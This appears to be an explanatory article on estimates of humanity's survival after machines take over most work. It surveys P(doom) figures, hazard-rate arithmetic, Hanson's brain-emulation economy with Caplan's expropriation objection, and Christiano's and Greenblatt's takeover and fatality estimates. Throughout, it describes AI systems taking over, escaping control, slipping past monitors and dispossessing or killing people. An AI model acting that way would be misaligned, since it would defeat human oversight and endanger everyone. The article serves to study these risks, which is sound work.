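# Estimating whether humanity survives the first years of a machine-dominated economy

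## What a survival probability measures

Economists, AI researchers and forecasters have tried to estimate how likely humanity is to survive the first years after machines take over most work. In a machine-dominated economy, machines do nearly all the work that people now do for pay, including physical work. No such economy has existed, so nobody can count how often populations have survived the change to one. The estimates come instead from economic models, chains of argument, surveys and forecasting contests, and they put the risk of disaster anywhere from well under one percent to near certainty.

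The worry about automation is that AI will gain too much power, since automation doesn't kill anyone by itself. David Krueger, who runs the nonprofit Evitable, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) that people hand over more and more power to AI as it automates more of the economy.

### The figures in the press

Most people have seen such estimates as single percentages in the news. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend), publicly backed him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%. Hubinger called the risk from today's models low and, according to the Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*,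 was giving his personal view, not the company's.

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* listed several estimates of the probability of AI doom: 99.99% from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville; around 20% from Elon Musk; 10–20% from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton; and 10–25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It listed Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and later founded AMI Labs, without a percentage; he rated doom far less likely than a nuclear holocaust. TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* gives an earlier estimate of his as under 0.01%, about a ten-thousandth of Yampolskiy's.

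Some of that gap is real disagreement, and some of it arises because the speakers weren't all talking about the same event. Hinton is the clearest case, because he has given similar figures for two different events and two different deadlines. In Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, his 10–20% was the chance that AI systems take control away from people. In The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?*, the same range was the chance of human extinction within three decades. In September 2026 he told the BBC that 10% was "not an unreasonable estimate" for AI killing all humans within one decade, according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026).

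Amodei's figure is vaguer. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, in Axios, gave it as a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include outcomes far less severe than extinction. Business Insider reported Musk's 10–20% as the chance of AI destroying humanity. TechRadar reported LeCun's tiny figure alongside a definition of doom that included both an AI takeover and the destruction of humanity. LeCun is no less dismissive of extinction alone, and *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* (De Agostini, 2026) reported that he was not worried about it at all.

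According to Tangermann, in *Researcher Estimates 99.9 Percent Chance AI Will Destroy Humankind*, Yampolskiy expected AI to wipe out humanity within 100 years. His reasoning started from the assumption that people build general superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The probability attributed to him is 99.9% in Tangermann, 99.99% in Axios and 99.999999% in TechRadar. The corresponding probabilities of survival are one in a thousand, one in ten thousand and one in a hundred million, a difference that is easy to miss when the figures are given as probabilities of doom.

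### Death, takeover and loss of control

Extinction is the death of all humans. Humanity survives if some people are still alive at the end of the period the forecaster has chosen, even if nine in ten have died. Takeover means that AI systems gain decisive control over the world against human wishes. Disempowerment is the permanent loss of human control over the future, whether or not people die. It doesn't require a takeover, because people could give control away gradually. Philosophers use the wider term "existential catastrophe" for extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

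Extinction would leave humans with no control over anything, so a consistent forecaster can't give disempowerment a lower probability than extinction. Either takeover or extinction could happen without the other. A terrorist group could use AI to design a virus that kills everyone without any AI system taking over, or AI systems could take over and leave people alive. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, distinguishes between losing control and dying. Axios quoted him as expecting humans to permanently lose control of any superintelligence they build without better alignment, but as saying only that most people *could* die if that happens.

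P(doom) is an informal name for a person's probability of an AI catastrophe, but its users have never agreed on what counts as one. Axios noted that some mean literal extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control. The term seems to date from a 2009 comment by the programmer Tim Tyler on LessWrong, a discussion site of the rationalist community. It reached a wider public in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and prominent researchers, including Hinton, began to warn of the dangers of AI.

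### Five choices behind a figure

Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes the psychologist Philip Tetlock's remedy for vague expert predictions, which is to tie the forecast to something measurable, set a deadline, and wait. Nobody could check a forecast of human extinction that came true. For survival in a machine-dominated economy, an event and a deadline also leave too much open. A forecaster has to decide which event counts, when the forecast period starts, how long it lasts, which causes to include, and whether to assume that people take steps to protect themselves.

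The main choices for the event being forecast are that everyone dies, that most people die, or that humans lose control, and a forecaster can switch between them without noticing. Business Insider listed three bad outcomes described by Yampolskiy, and humanity fails to survive only in the first, in which everyone dies. In the second, everyone suffers so much that they wish for death, and in the third, humans lose their purpose because machines do every job better.

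The start date matters because nearly all the figures in the press count from the day the speaker gave them. A survival estimate for a machine-dominated economy counts from the transition, whenever that comes. Someone who expects the transition in 2080 can, without contradiction, be calm about the next ten years and very gloomy about the ten years after 2080.

Estimates also cover different lengths of time. Hubinger's covers ten years and Yampolskiy's a hundred. The period can also change when someone else reports the estimate. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times article puts the chance of more than 10% within "this decade", while Hubinger had written about the next ten years, so the summary cuts the period by more than half but keeps the same percentage.

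P(doom) counts only deaths or losses that AI causes. Forecasters include those caused by AI systems that escape control, and may or may not include those caused by people who use AI as a weapon. A survival probability, strictly speaking, covers every threat, including nuclear war and asteroids. The difference can be large. Harford reports figures from the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI forecasters estimate the probability of disasters of various sizes. They gave less than a 5% chance that AI kills roughly a billion people by 2050 (less than 0.5% by 2030), but an 8.5% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050. Someone pessimistic about the world in general could therefore give humanity poor odds of surviving in a machine-dominated economy while attributing little of the risk to AI.

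Speakers most often leave the last choice, about countermeasures, unstated. Christiano warns about a superintelligence built *without* more robust alignment, so his warning describes what happens if people fail to solve a problem they are working on. LeCun assumes that people will solve it. According to De Agostini, he regards recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of their test environments as entirely preventable results of bad engineering, and most of the risks that others fear as technical and organisational problems that people can deal with. The two could agree about what an uncontrolled system would do and still give very different probabilities. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* therefore sorts the estimates by each person's reasoning on whether outside control of AI can suffice. It also warns against comparing the numbers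 directly, because their conditions, time horizons and definitions of doom vary.

### Risk that builds up year by year

Two calculations can convert one kind of figure into another, and one of them deals with the length of the window.

The hazard rate is the chance that the disaster strikes in a given period, if it has not struck before. To survive ten years, humanity has to get through the first year, then the second, and so on, so the chance of surviving *n* periods is a product:

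$$S_n = (1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_n)$$

Here $h_1$ is the hazard in the first period, $h_2$ the hazard in the second, and so on. With a constant hazard of 2% a year, the probability of surviving ten years is $0.98^{10}$, or about 82%. The table gives the same calculation for other constant hazards over the three windows that appear in the press figures.

| Yearly hazard | Survival after 10 years | After 30 years | After 100 years |
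|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 97% | 90% |
| 1% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 2% | 82% | 55% | 13% |
| 5% | 60% | 21% | 0.6% |

A small yearly risk adds up to a large one if it continues for long enough. Yampolskiy makes a similar argument in Tangermann's report, where he says that a system making a billion decisions a second for a hundred years will eventually go wrong. His figure of a 99.9% chance of extinction within a century is also less extreme about the near future than it sounds. Spread evenly, it is a hazard of a little under 7% a year, which leaves humanity about an even chance of surviving the first ten years. The Los Angeles Times' slip matters because a 10% risk over ten years implies a hazard of about 1% a year, while a 10% risk by the end of 2030 implies more than twice that.

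The hazard need not be constant, though. Suppose it is 10% in the first year after the transition and halves every year after that. The probability of surviving ten years is then about 81%, almost the same as with a steady 2% hazard. After thirty years it is still about 81%, compared with 55% for the steady hazard. Two forecasters could therefore agree on the chance of surviving the first decade but disagree about whether most of the danger would then be over. Converting a ten-year estimate into a hundred-year one, or the reverse, requires an assumption about how the hazard changes over time.

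### Risk given the transition, and risk by a date

All these probabilities are credences, which express how strongly a person believes something. They aren't measured frequencies, like an insurer's figure for how often houses burn down. Someone with a 10% credence in extinction finds it about as likely as drawing the one black ball from a bag of ten balls. Hinton calls such numbers wild guesses.

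A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another has happened. The chance that a passenger drowns on a ferry crossing is minute, but the chance that a passenger drowns given that the ferry sinks may be one in three. Both figures can be true of the same ferry, so it would be a mistake to treat them as rival estimates of its safety.

Survival estimates invite exactly this mistake. Let *M* stand for the arrival of a machine-dominated economy by some date and *D* for the disaster by that same date. Then

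$$P(D) = P(M)\,P(D \mid M) + P(\text{not } M)\,P(D \mid \text{not } M)$$

where the vertical bar reads "given". In words, the risk by a date is the chance that the transition comes by then, times the risk given the transition, plus whatever risk there is without it. Take a forecaster who thinks the transition has a 40% chance of coming by 2050, puts the risk of disaster by 2050 at 10% if it does, and at 1% if it doesn't. Her total is 4% plus 0.6%, or 4.6%. Quoted alone, it sounds like the view of someone with little fear of the transition, yet she thinks that the transition itself carries a one-in-ten risk.

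A forecast that ends on a calendar date can also leave out part of the dangerous period. If the transition comes in 2048, a forecast of the risk before 2050 covers only the first two years. Dividing that risk by the probability of a transition before 2050 therefore gives the risk only for the years between the transition and 2050, which may be well below the risk over the first ten years.

### When the clock starts

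Forecasters have studied the date more than any other term in this formula. They usually ask about the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence), roughly AI that can do nearly all the work people do, though the exact definition varies by survey. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a large recent survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. In April and May 2026, the institute questioned a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record on questions that resolved within months or a few years). The survey defined AGI as a system on the market that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and that costs at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

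The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these by 80% gives overall chances of AGI of roughly 20%, 40% and 60% by those dates, though combining medians from two separate questions may not match any one panelist's view. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100 and, assuming it happens, a 50% chance by 2047.

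A machine-dominated economy could well come later than AGI on this definition, which excludes physical work and counts a system as AGI even if it costs five times as much as a person. But the panel may be underestimating the pace of AI progress. Its median forecasts for the end of 2026 were that AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person between three and four hours. A model reached three hours and six minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed.

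Coxon's warning about the end of the decade assumes a much faster schedule, and the schedule changes what a headline figure implies. Hubinger's decade ends in 2036. On the panel's dates, the chance of AGI by then is below 20%. If all the danger comes through AGI, a 10% risk of extinction by 2036 would therefore require a more than 50% chance that AGI, once it arrives, kills everyone within a few years. For someone who is 80% sure of AGI by 2036, the same 10% risk requires that chance to be only 12.5%.

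## Hanson's economy of brain emulations and Caplan's objection

The economist Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes one version of a machine-dominated economy, in which the machines are brain emulations, or ems. An em is software that copies a particular human brain and behaves as that person would. Engineers could make one if they had cheap, fast computers, a scan detailed enough to show how the brain's cells connect, and a good model of how each type of cell responds to signals. Hanson assumes that people can copy an em, erase it, or run it faster or slower, but cannot edit it. Its motives and habits therefore stay human, which lets him apply ordinary economics to it.

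Hanson hoped that humans could live through this era as wealthy retirees. His colleague and fellow economist Bryan Caplan replied with a short calculation, estimating that they would have only about a 60% chance of keeping their property for one year.

### Wages, growth and the length of the era

Skilled people earn high wages because many firms want them and there are few to hire. In Hanson's economy, a firm that wants another good engineer can copy one. Suppose an em engineer earns $20 an hour, and the computers, energy and cooling to run it cost $1 an hour. Whoever pays for one more copy gains $19 an hour, so people keep making copies, the copies compete for work, and the wage falls until it barely covers the running cost. Hanson expects that cost to be well below what a human needs to live on, so humans couldn't keep their jobs by accepting lower pay.

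Copying also removes a limit on growth. Factories can already make machines quickly, but more machines help little without more workers, and the number of workers grows slowly. If factories could make the workers too, the whole economy could grow about as fast as factories can reproduce themselves. In a passage Caplan quotes in his June 2016 review on Econlib, Hanson mentions 3D printers that can print about half their own components in three days. If making the other half took no longer, a printer could copy itself in a week, and if it took ten times as long, in five weeks.

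Hanson's other argument for fast growth comes from history. In a talk also called *The Age of Em*, he said that the economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by foraging, every 1,000 years under farming, and every 15 years in the industrial era. Farming therefore sped up growth about 250-fold, and industry about 67-fold. Another jump of between 67 and 250 times would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. The book's calculation gives one week to one month, and Hanson settled on one month. But three eras give only two jumps to extrapolate from, and Hanson himself called the method a weak clue.

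Hanson expects the em era to last a year or two before something else, perhaps another jump in growth, replaces it. At one doubling a month, the economy would double 12 to 24 times in that period, which would take the industrial economy 180 to 360 years. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), he put the typical speed of ems at 1,000 times that of a human, so an em running at that speed throughout the era would experience one or two thousand years.

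### Living on investments

All humans would have to retire at once. But they would start out owning everything the em economy grew from, and Hanson argues that if the economy doubles every month, their capital will too.

The sums are very favourable to retirees. Let $T$ be the doubling time of the economy, and suppose that investments grow as fast as the economy does. Someone who spends $C$ per unit of time can live on the returns for ever, without touching the capital, with savings of

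$$W = \frac{C\,T}{\ln 2} \approx 1.44\,C\,T$$

$W$ is almost 22 years' worth of spending at today's doubling time of 15 years, and about six weeks' worth at a doubling time of one month.

Humans as a group could also get richer even if their share of the economy collapsed. An economy that doubles every month is 4,096 times as large after a year. If humans then owned only a thousandth of it, they would own about four times as much as the entire world economy at the start of the year. This assumes that wealth still buys as much food and land as before. Hanson expects ems to crowd into a few very dense cities and leave the rest of the Earth to humans, "at least for a while".

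Enormous total wealth doesn't help a person who owns none of it. Many people have little besides their ability to work, and Hanson says they will starve unless they acquire insurance or some arrangement for sharing before their wages disappear. He recommends making such arrangements and guesses that some places will and others won't. Humanity could survive even if a large part of the population died for lack of them.

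This also depends on ems respecting human property. Hanson is hopeful because people today don't kill retirees and take their savings, even though retirees no longer produce anything. Some people are fond of particular retirees, and killing or robbing retirees would also threaten the legal, financial and political systems everyone else relies on. If ems share these systems with humans and have social ties to them, they may hold back for the same reasons. Hanson also estimates that ems would have useful careers of about a century of their own time before retiring to a slower speed, so a rule that let workers rob retired humans would set an alarming precedent for them.

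Hanson still made this argument in 2024, when he debated Liron Shapira, who puts the chance of AI doom at around 50%. According to Shapira's *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate* (2024), Hanson thought one of the biggest risks was that people would treat AIs as a separate category and build separate legal, financial and political systems for them. AIs that later became more powerful than humans would then have less to lose by turning on people. He had made a similar complaint in a 2023 Quillette essay, *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, in which he attributed part of the urge to "other" AIs to prejudice (excerpted in Panickssery, 2023).

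Other critics argue that property rights fail once humans lose their political leverage. Caplan granted for the sake of argument that these rights would almost always hold, and asked how long that would remain true.

### From 0.5% per generation to 40% per year

Caplan's objection is that ems live through millennia in one human year. Even if each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, he wrote, the chance per human year would be around 40%. He gave no derivation, but the figure follows from the product rule for repeated risks if there are about 100 generations in a year:

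$$1-(1-0.005)^{100} \approx 0.39$$

A hundred generations of 30 years take 3,000 years, so ems would have to run about 3,000 times as fast as humans to fit them into one year. That fits Caplan's word "millennia", but it is three times the typical speed Hanson gave. At 1,000 times human speed, a year contains about 33 generations of 30 years, and the risk falls to about 15%. It falls further if a generation means a century-long em career.

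| Em speed and length of a generation | Generations per human year | Risk in one year | Risk in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times human speed, 100 years | 10 | 5% | 10% |
| 1,000 times human speed, 30 years | 33 | 15% | 28% |
| 3,000 times human speed, 30 years | 100 | 39% | 63% |

Caplan's 0.5% is also an illustration. He didn't base it on any record of how often societies rob their retirees, and at 0.05% the risk over 100 generations would be only about 5%. His argument is still awkward for Hanson, because protection that seems reliable for one generation has to last for dozens. A two-year era, at 33 generations a year, would span 2,000 years of em history. For humans to have a 90% chance of keeping their property through it, the risk per generation would have to be below about one in 600.

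Caplan's calculation also treats each generation as a fresh draw with the same known risk. Suppose instead that nobody knows how safe the em institutions are. There is an even chance that they are perfectly safe, with a risk of zero in every generation, and an even chance that the risk is 1% in every generation. The average is still 0.5%, but the probability that humans keep their property for 100 generations is

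$$\tfrac12(1)+\tfrac12(0.99)^{100}\approx 0.68$$

instead of 0.61. Half of the probability now sits on a world in which the danger never adds up, however many generations pass. A long peace would also be reassuring. After 100 generations without expropriation, the probability that the institutions are the safe kind rises from 50% to 73%, and the risk for the next generation falls from 0.5% to about 0.27%.

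In the extreme case, there is a 0.5% chance that the first generation robs humanity and a 99.5% chance that no generation ever does, so humanity has a 99.5% chance of keeping its property over any period. A 0.5% risk in the first generation could therefore mean anything from a 61% to a 99.5% chance of keeping it over 100 generations, depending on how much of the uncertainty is about a fixed fact (what sort of institutions the ems have) and how much is about new accidents in each generation. Caplan's figure of 61% is the low end of that range, but the probability could be lower if the institutions get worse over time. They might, since each generation of ems would be further from the humans it descends from.

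The calculation gives the risk of expropriation. Caplan extended it to death in a second Econlib post, where he wrote that his argument implied that biological humans were "likely to be wiped out one year into the Age of Em". But his own figure for the year was 40%, and at 100 generations a year the risk doesn't pass 50% until about the seventeenth month. The step from expropriation to death is easier to defend in this economy than in most, because humans who lost their investments couldn't earn enough to live on. They would depend on charity from the ems who had taken their investments, or on whatever land they could still farm.

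Caplan's 40% was meant to show where Hanson's premises led, but he rejected those premises and didn't believe any of this would happen. If people ever made ems, he thought, they would mostly copy humble workaholics and select heavily for docility, so the ems would pose no serious threat even in the long run. Hanson answered that extreme submissiveness was implausible, and that workers today already accept far more ranking and orders than foragers would have, yet are still recognisably human. Docility would make humans safer, but it would also weaken the analogy with today's retirees that Hanson's hope depends on.

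### Human years or em years

In his reply, *Caplan on Age of Em* (2016), Hanson didn't dispute the arithmetic. He wrote that Caplan had taken him to be offering more reassurance than he could, and that a reasonable hope was quite different from "don't worry". He had few guarantees to give, he said, and even if humans survived the year or two of the em era, he could say little about what might happen afterwards. Caplan found this evasive. In the second post, he wrote "Never mind 'guarantees'" and asked whether his argument was wrong and, if so, why.

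One possible answer is that the risk doesn't build up in em years. If Caplan's 0.5% applied to 30 human years instead of 30 em years, the risk in one human year would be about 0.02%. The same assumption about how trustworthy each generation is can therefore give a yearly risk of 0.02% or 39%, depending only on whether the 30 years are human years or em years.

Expropriation would require the law to change or break down, and ems would do most of the lawmaking, so politics would probably move at em speed. At 1,000 times human speed, an em lives through almost three years in a day, long enough for factions to form, take power and lose it again. Attitudes to humans could change just as fast, since within a year the ems in charge would be many generations removed from those who had worked alongside humans.

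Seizing land or killing its owners by force would be slower, because ems would need machines to do it, and thinking faster wouldn't make those machines move faster. The time this takes depends on how quickly the economy can build things, so it may be better to measure it in economic doublings than in generations. A risk of 0.5% per monthly doubling comes to about 6% in a year. Retired ems might also slow things down, since they would live at lower speeds and have as much reason as humans to want lasting property rules.

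Hanson came close to this question in the 2024 debate. Shapira cited his grandfather's family, Jews in Poland, as people the rule of law had failed. Hanson granted that laws can change suddenly, but said this mattered less to a visitor than to someone who planned to retire in a country. Even in 1935, he said, a week's trip to Germany might have been all right. The em era lasts a year or two by the calendar, so humans living through it resemble visitors. But if politics runs at em speed, they will live through a millennium or more of it, which makes them more like retirees. By Hanson's own reasoning, they would then need to judge the law over the long term.

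### Whether the economy could double every month

Caplan called monthly doubling the book's "single craziest claim". He expected hundreds of bottlenecks, from zoning rules to scarce natural resources, and pointed out that if ems were bad at even one crucial task, humans would have to do it at their usual speed. Hanson replied that someone could have said the same before farming or industry, and that people overcame the obstacles both times. He added that a city or nation that removed the new obstacles might quickly dominate the world, so some government would have a strong motive to try. Caplan answered that obstacles multiply as growth speeds up, so monthly doubling requires people to overcome them faster and faster.

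Caplan thought that even a doubling of today's growth rate would be amazing, and that one in a million was a generous probability for the economy doubling monthly if ems arrived. That is very confident, given that on Hanson's figures the growth rate has already jumped more than fiftyfold twice. But Hanson has little evidence for the particular speed he predicts, and his figure has changed a little. In *AI risk, again* (2023), he wrote of an economy that doubles every few months or faster, and Shapira reported in 2024 that Hanson's main scenario had a doubling time of two months.

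If the danger grows with the economy, slower growth would make each human year safer, because the ems' power would outgrow that of humans more gradually. But the em era would also last longer. Suppose it lasts for 12 doublings of the economy, which would take a year at Hanson's pace. If growth were only twice as fast as today, each doubling would take seven and a half years and the era would last 90 years. At 0.5% per doubling, the risk over the whole era would still be 6%, but spread over 90 years instead of one.

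If the risk instead builds up with each em generation, and ems still think 1,000 times as fast as humans, those 90 years contain 3,000 generations. On Caplan's assumption of independent 0.5% risks, humans would have practically no chance of keeping their property to the end. So even if Caplan is right to doubt Hanson's growth forecast, the retirees' property isn't safe unless the bottlenecks also make ems slower, for instance by keeping computer hardware expensive. Slow growth would also raise the savings each retiree needs from six weeks' spending to almost 11 years' worth.

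### Hanson's own numbers

Hanson doesn't seem to have published a probability that humans survive the em era, though he has given numbers that a reader could mistake for one.

Caplan asked Hanson how he valued different futures and published the answers in an Econlib post in June 2016. On a scale from 0 for the worst case to 10 for the best, Hanson gave 2 to a future in which humans never develop AI and eventually die out naturally. He gave 5 to one that reaches the em stage, and 4.9 if biological humans go extinct a year later. The ratings measure how good each outcome would be, not how likely it is. Caplan was appalled that imminent human extinction lowered the score by only a tenth of a point. Hanson replied in the comments that a fall from 5.0 to 4.9 is a huge harm if the total value of the future is huge. The exchange may help explain why the book covers human survival so briefly, since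 Hanson counts ems among humanity's descendants.

Shapira's *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk* gives Hanson's p(doom) as under 1%. Shapira traces this low figure to the seven assumptions behind "foom", a scenario in which a single AI suddenly explodes in power. A weak system has to improve itself by many orders of magnitude, across many domains, while its makers fail to notice and stop it. It must also pursue its own goals, escape human control, and have values that have drifted from those of its creators, while no other AI notices and opposes it. If the seven assumptions were independent and each had a 50% chance of being true, the chance of all seven being true would be 0.8%. The 50% is Shapira's illustration. In the debate, Hanson said only that each element is "kind of unlikely" and the whole "pretty unlikely".

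Shapira objected that the assumptions aren't independent, because a system that improves that fast would probably also get past its monitors. Hanson replied that Shapira would have to name the underlying event that would make them all come true together. Even if Hanson is right, a figure of under 1% for that scenario leaves out the danger Caplan described, in which no single AI takes over but a whole society of ems changes its mind about respecting human property.

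By one second-hand account, Hanson, who expected AI to come mostly as brain emulations, has put the wider existential risk from it at between 1% and 50%. That range includes dangers such as an AI arms race that ends in war, and it is too wide to be much help in estimating the risk to the retirees. Elsewhere he has sounded more confident. Shapira's *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* (2023) quotes him as expecting some AI-run ventures to suffer the equivalent of a coup, while "bio humans as a whole would do fine" as long as each venture is a small part of the world. This is an argument for spreading investments widely, which protects against coups that strike one firm at a time but not against a change in the law that covers every human shareholder.

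Hanson also expects the danger to be far off. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he said human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts this year gave a much earlier median date of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100.

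## Christiano's estimate for the first ten years, and how many would die in a takeover

Hanson gave no probability for this period, but Paul Christiano did in April 2023. In a short post on LessWrong, he estimated a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. Unlike most estimates in the press, his counts from the transition.

Christiano counts the ten years from when somebody builds the AI, which could be years before machines do most of the work. That period therefore includes the transition and perhaps only the early part of the machine-dominated economy.

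### One set of beliefs, several answers

People often asked Christiano how likely a really bad outcome from AI was, and he wrote the post because the answer depends on which version of the question they mean. He gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover. By takeover he meant that AI systems govern the world and people have failed to build ones that share their values or care much about helping them. Of the 22 percentage points, 15 were for takeover by systems that humans build, and 7 were for those systems not taking over but building smarter ones that do.

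Christiano's 20% chance that most humans die combines an 11% chance that they die from a takeover and a 9% chance that they die from other causes, such as a more destructive war or terrorism, in the rapid change that powerful AI would bring. He wouldn't say that all of those people had died "from AI", but he doubted that the distinction would comfort many people.

Christiano's largest figure was a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future within the ten years. It combines 22% for takeover, 9% for mass death without a takeover, and 15% for other failures, such as a permanent dystopia, unwise commitments, or people driving themselves crazy. The same numbers can be regrouped into five outcomes that don't overlap.

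| Outcome ten years after powerful AI | Probability |
|---|---|
| Takeover, most people dead | 11% |
| Takeover, most people alive | 11% |
| No takeover, most people dead from war or other causes | 9% |
| No takeover, most people alive, future irreversibly damaged | 15% |
| None of these | 54% |

Christiano therefore thought it 80% likely that most people would survive the ten years, and 54% likely that humanity would avoid ruining its future. The 26-point difference is the probability that most people survive but humans lose control or ruin their prospects in some other way.

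Neither figure gives the chance that at least some humans survive, because by "most" Christiano meant more than half. A disaster that killed five billion people and spared three billion would count. He also used the same 9% for mass death without a takeover and for extinction without one. When a reader questioned this, he admitted he had been imprecise but thought the two probabilities were fairly close. Their closeness is hard to accept for wars, which could kill most people without killing everyone. By his numbers, extinction within ten years is at most 20% likely and could be much less likely.

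The two takeover rows are also approximate. The 11% for deaths has a ten-year limit, while Christiano set no limit on the 22% for takeover. He later said that almost all of the takeover risk falls within ten years of powerful AI, so the even split is roughly right. But if some takeovers kill people more slowly, more than half eventually kill most of humanity.

Christiano warned readers not to take any of these numbers too seriously. He said to treat the percentages as having half a significant figure, and that he might answer 50% to a question one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. That changes the odds by a factor of two in either direction, which would put his 20% anywhere between 11% and 33%. Only the 15% for takeover by human-built systems had much to do with his work. He advised against deferring to that number, and even more strongly against deferring to the others.

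### Christiano's later figures

These estimates assume that people do their best to prevent a disaster. In the comments, Christiano guessed that takeover by human-built systems would be about 50% likely if nobody tried to avoid it, compared with 15% in his main estimate. On those numbers, prevention removes about 70% of the risk. He added that "no effort" was hard to define, because companies would fix some of the problem just to sell a good product.

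A reader who put the risk above 95% was making a different assumption, that people would try to prevent takeover and fail. Christiano thought they still had a real disagreement. He had very little idea how serious the problem would be, and suggested that anyone confident that it was real and hard to fix might double his takeover figures.

He sounded much more alarmed in 2026. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that AI might fully automate AI research within several months to several years, and that there was now a meaningful risk of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), in September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. A steady 4% a year would add up to 11.5% over three years, so he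 seems to have expected the yearly risk to rise to about 6% in the second and third years.

In November he gave a series of public lectures in Toronto. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours reported, in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), that he put the chance of takeover at "something like a coin flip" if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. Infobae noted that he expected the true risk to be much lower because the industry wouldn't go at full speed. The coin flip estimate closely resembles his 50% from 2023, which also described a world without precautions. El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026) left out the condition and gave the coin flip as the chance of takeover in the next few years.

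On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2026, Christiano said the risk over the next year looked more like 10% than 1%. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), a post on the blog thezvi, summarised this as a risk of more than 10% unless development slows significantly. But in the passage the post quotes, Christiano put the risk at "significantly more than 10%" only if developers go full speed ahead without precautions that would slow them down much.

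Part of the change since 2023 comes from shorter timelines. In Dwarkesh Patel's earlier interview *Paul Christiano*, Christiano's timelines were a 15% chance by 2030 and 40% by 2040. By November 2026 he saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development didn't slow. Suppose he now thinks powerful AI is 60% likely within three years. His 15% risk over those years would then imply a 25% risk given powerful AI, close to the 22% of 2023. So he could have become much more worried about the next three years without changing his mind about how dangerous the transition is.

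Christiano has been less precise about deaths. El Diario de Sonora reported that he said it was reasonably likely that many people would die during the transition or soon after, if the environment didn't stay habitable. He also told his audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of their deaths, which, taken literally, ranks it above cancer and heart disease. But he doesn't seem to have updated his 2023 estimate that about half of takeovers would kill most people.

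### Greenblatt's route from takeover to death

Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, took up that step in more detail. His estimate is that, if misaligned AIs take over, about half of the people then alive die in expectation, and that literal extinction is about 25% likely. (Misaligned AIs are ones that act egregiously against their developers' intentions.) "In expectation" means averaged over the possible outcomes. In a quarter of takeovers everyone dies, and in the other three quarters an average of about 35% of people do:

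$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.35 \approx 0.51$$

Greenblatt counts only takeovers in which AIs seize effectively all power, and excludes cases where they buy it from humans in deals they then honour. He also leaves out futures in which emulated minds hold a significant share of the power, so his percentages don't apply to Hanson's economy. His definition of death includes changing someone's brain against their will so much that they become a very different person, and turning someone into software if they would object on reflection.

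Christiano describes three ways people might die. AIs might kill them to win or keep power, and failed takeover attempts could also kill many. After a successful takeover, the AIs' industry might grow until it boils the oceans or takes the Earth apart for materials. Or the AIs might want people dead, or want to do something to them that amounts to killing them.

Industrial growth contributes most to his extinction figure. He thinks it would kill everyone if the AIs had no reason to keep humans alive, but that they probably would have one. He puts the chance of at least a small motive at 85%, and the chance that a small motive isn't enough at about 20%. A small motive might fail because the AIs are impatient, because rival AIs are racing each other and can't coordinate, or because they never get round to such a minor priority. Multiplying gives

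$$0.85 \times (1-0.20) = 0.68$$

or roughly a 70% chance that people are spared. He then improves the odds a little, because the AIs might care a great deal about humans or might not want to expand quickly. That leaves a 25% chance that growth kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

Greenblatt adds a 4% chance of extinction from AIs that want to harm people. If industrial growth doesn't cause extinction, he expects the struggle for power to kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone. The three extinction risks total about 23%, which he rounds to 25%. He called the exercise "pretty low-effort notes". In the comments, he later raised the chance that growth kills more than half of humanity from 25% to 35%, and the chance of something like extinction from 15% to 25%. If the second revision also refers to growth alone and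 the other risks stay the same, his total for extinction rises to about a third.

### Whether slight concern would be enough

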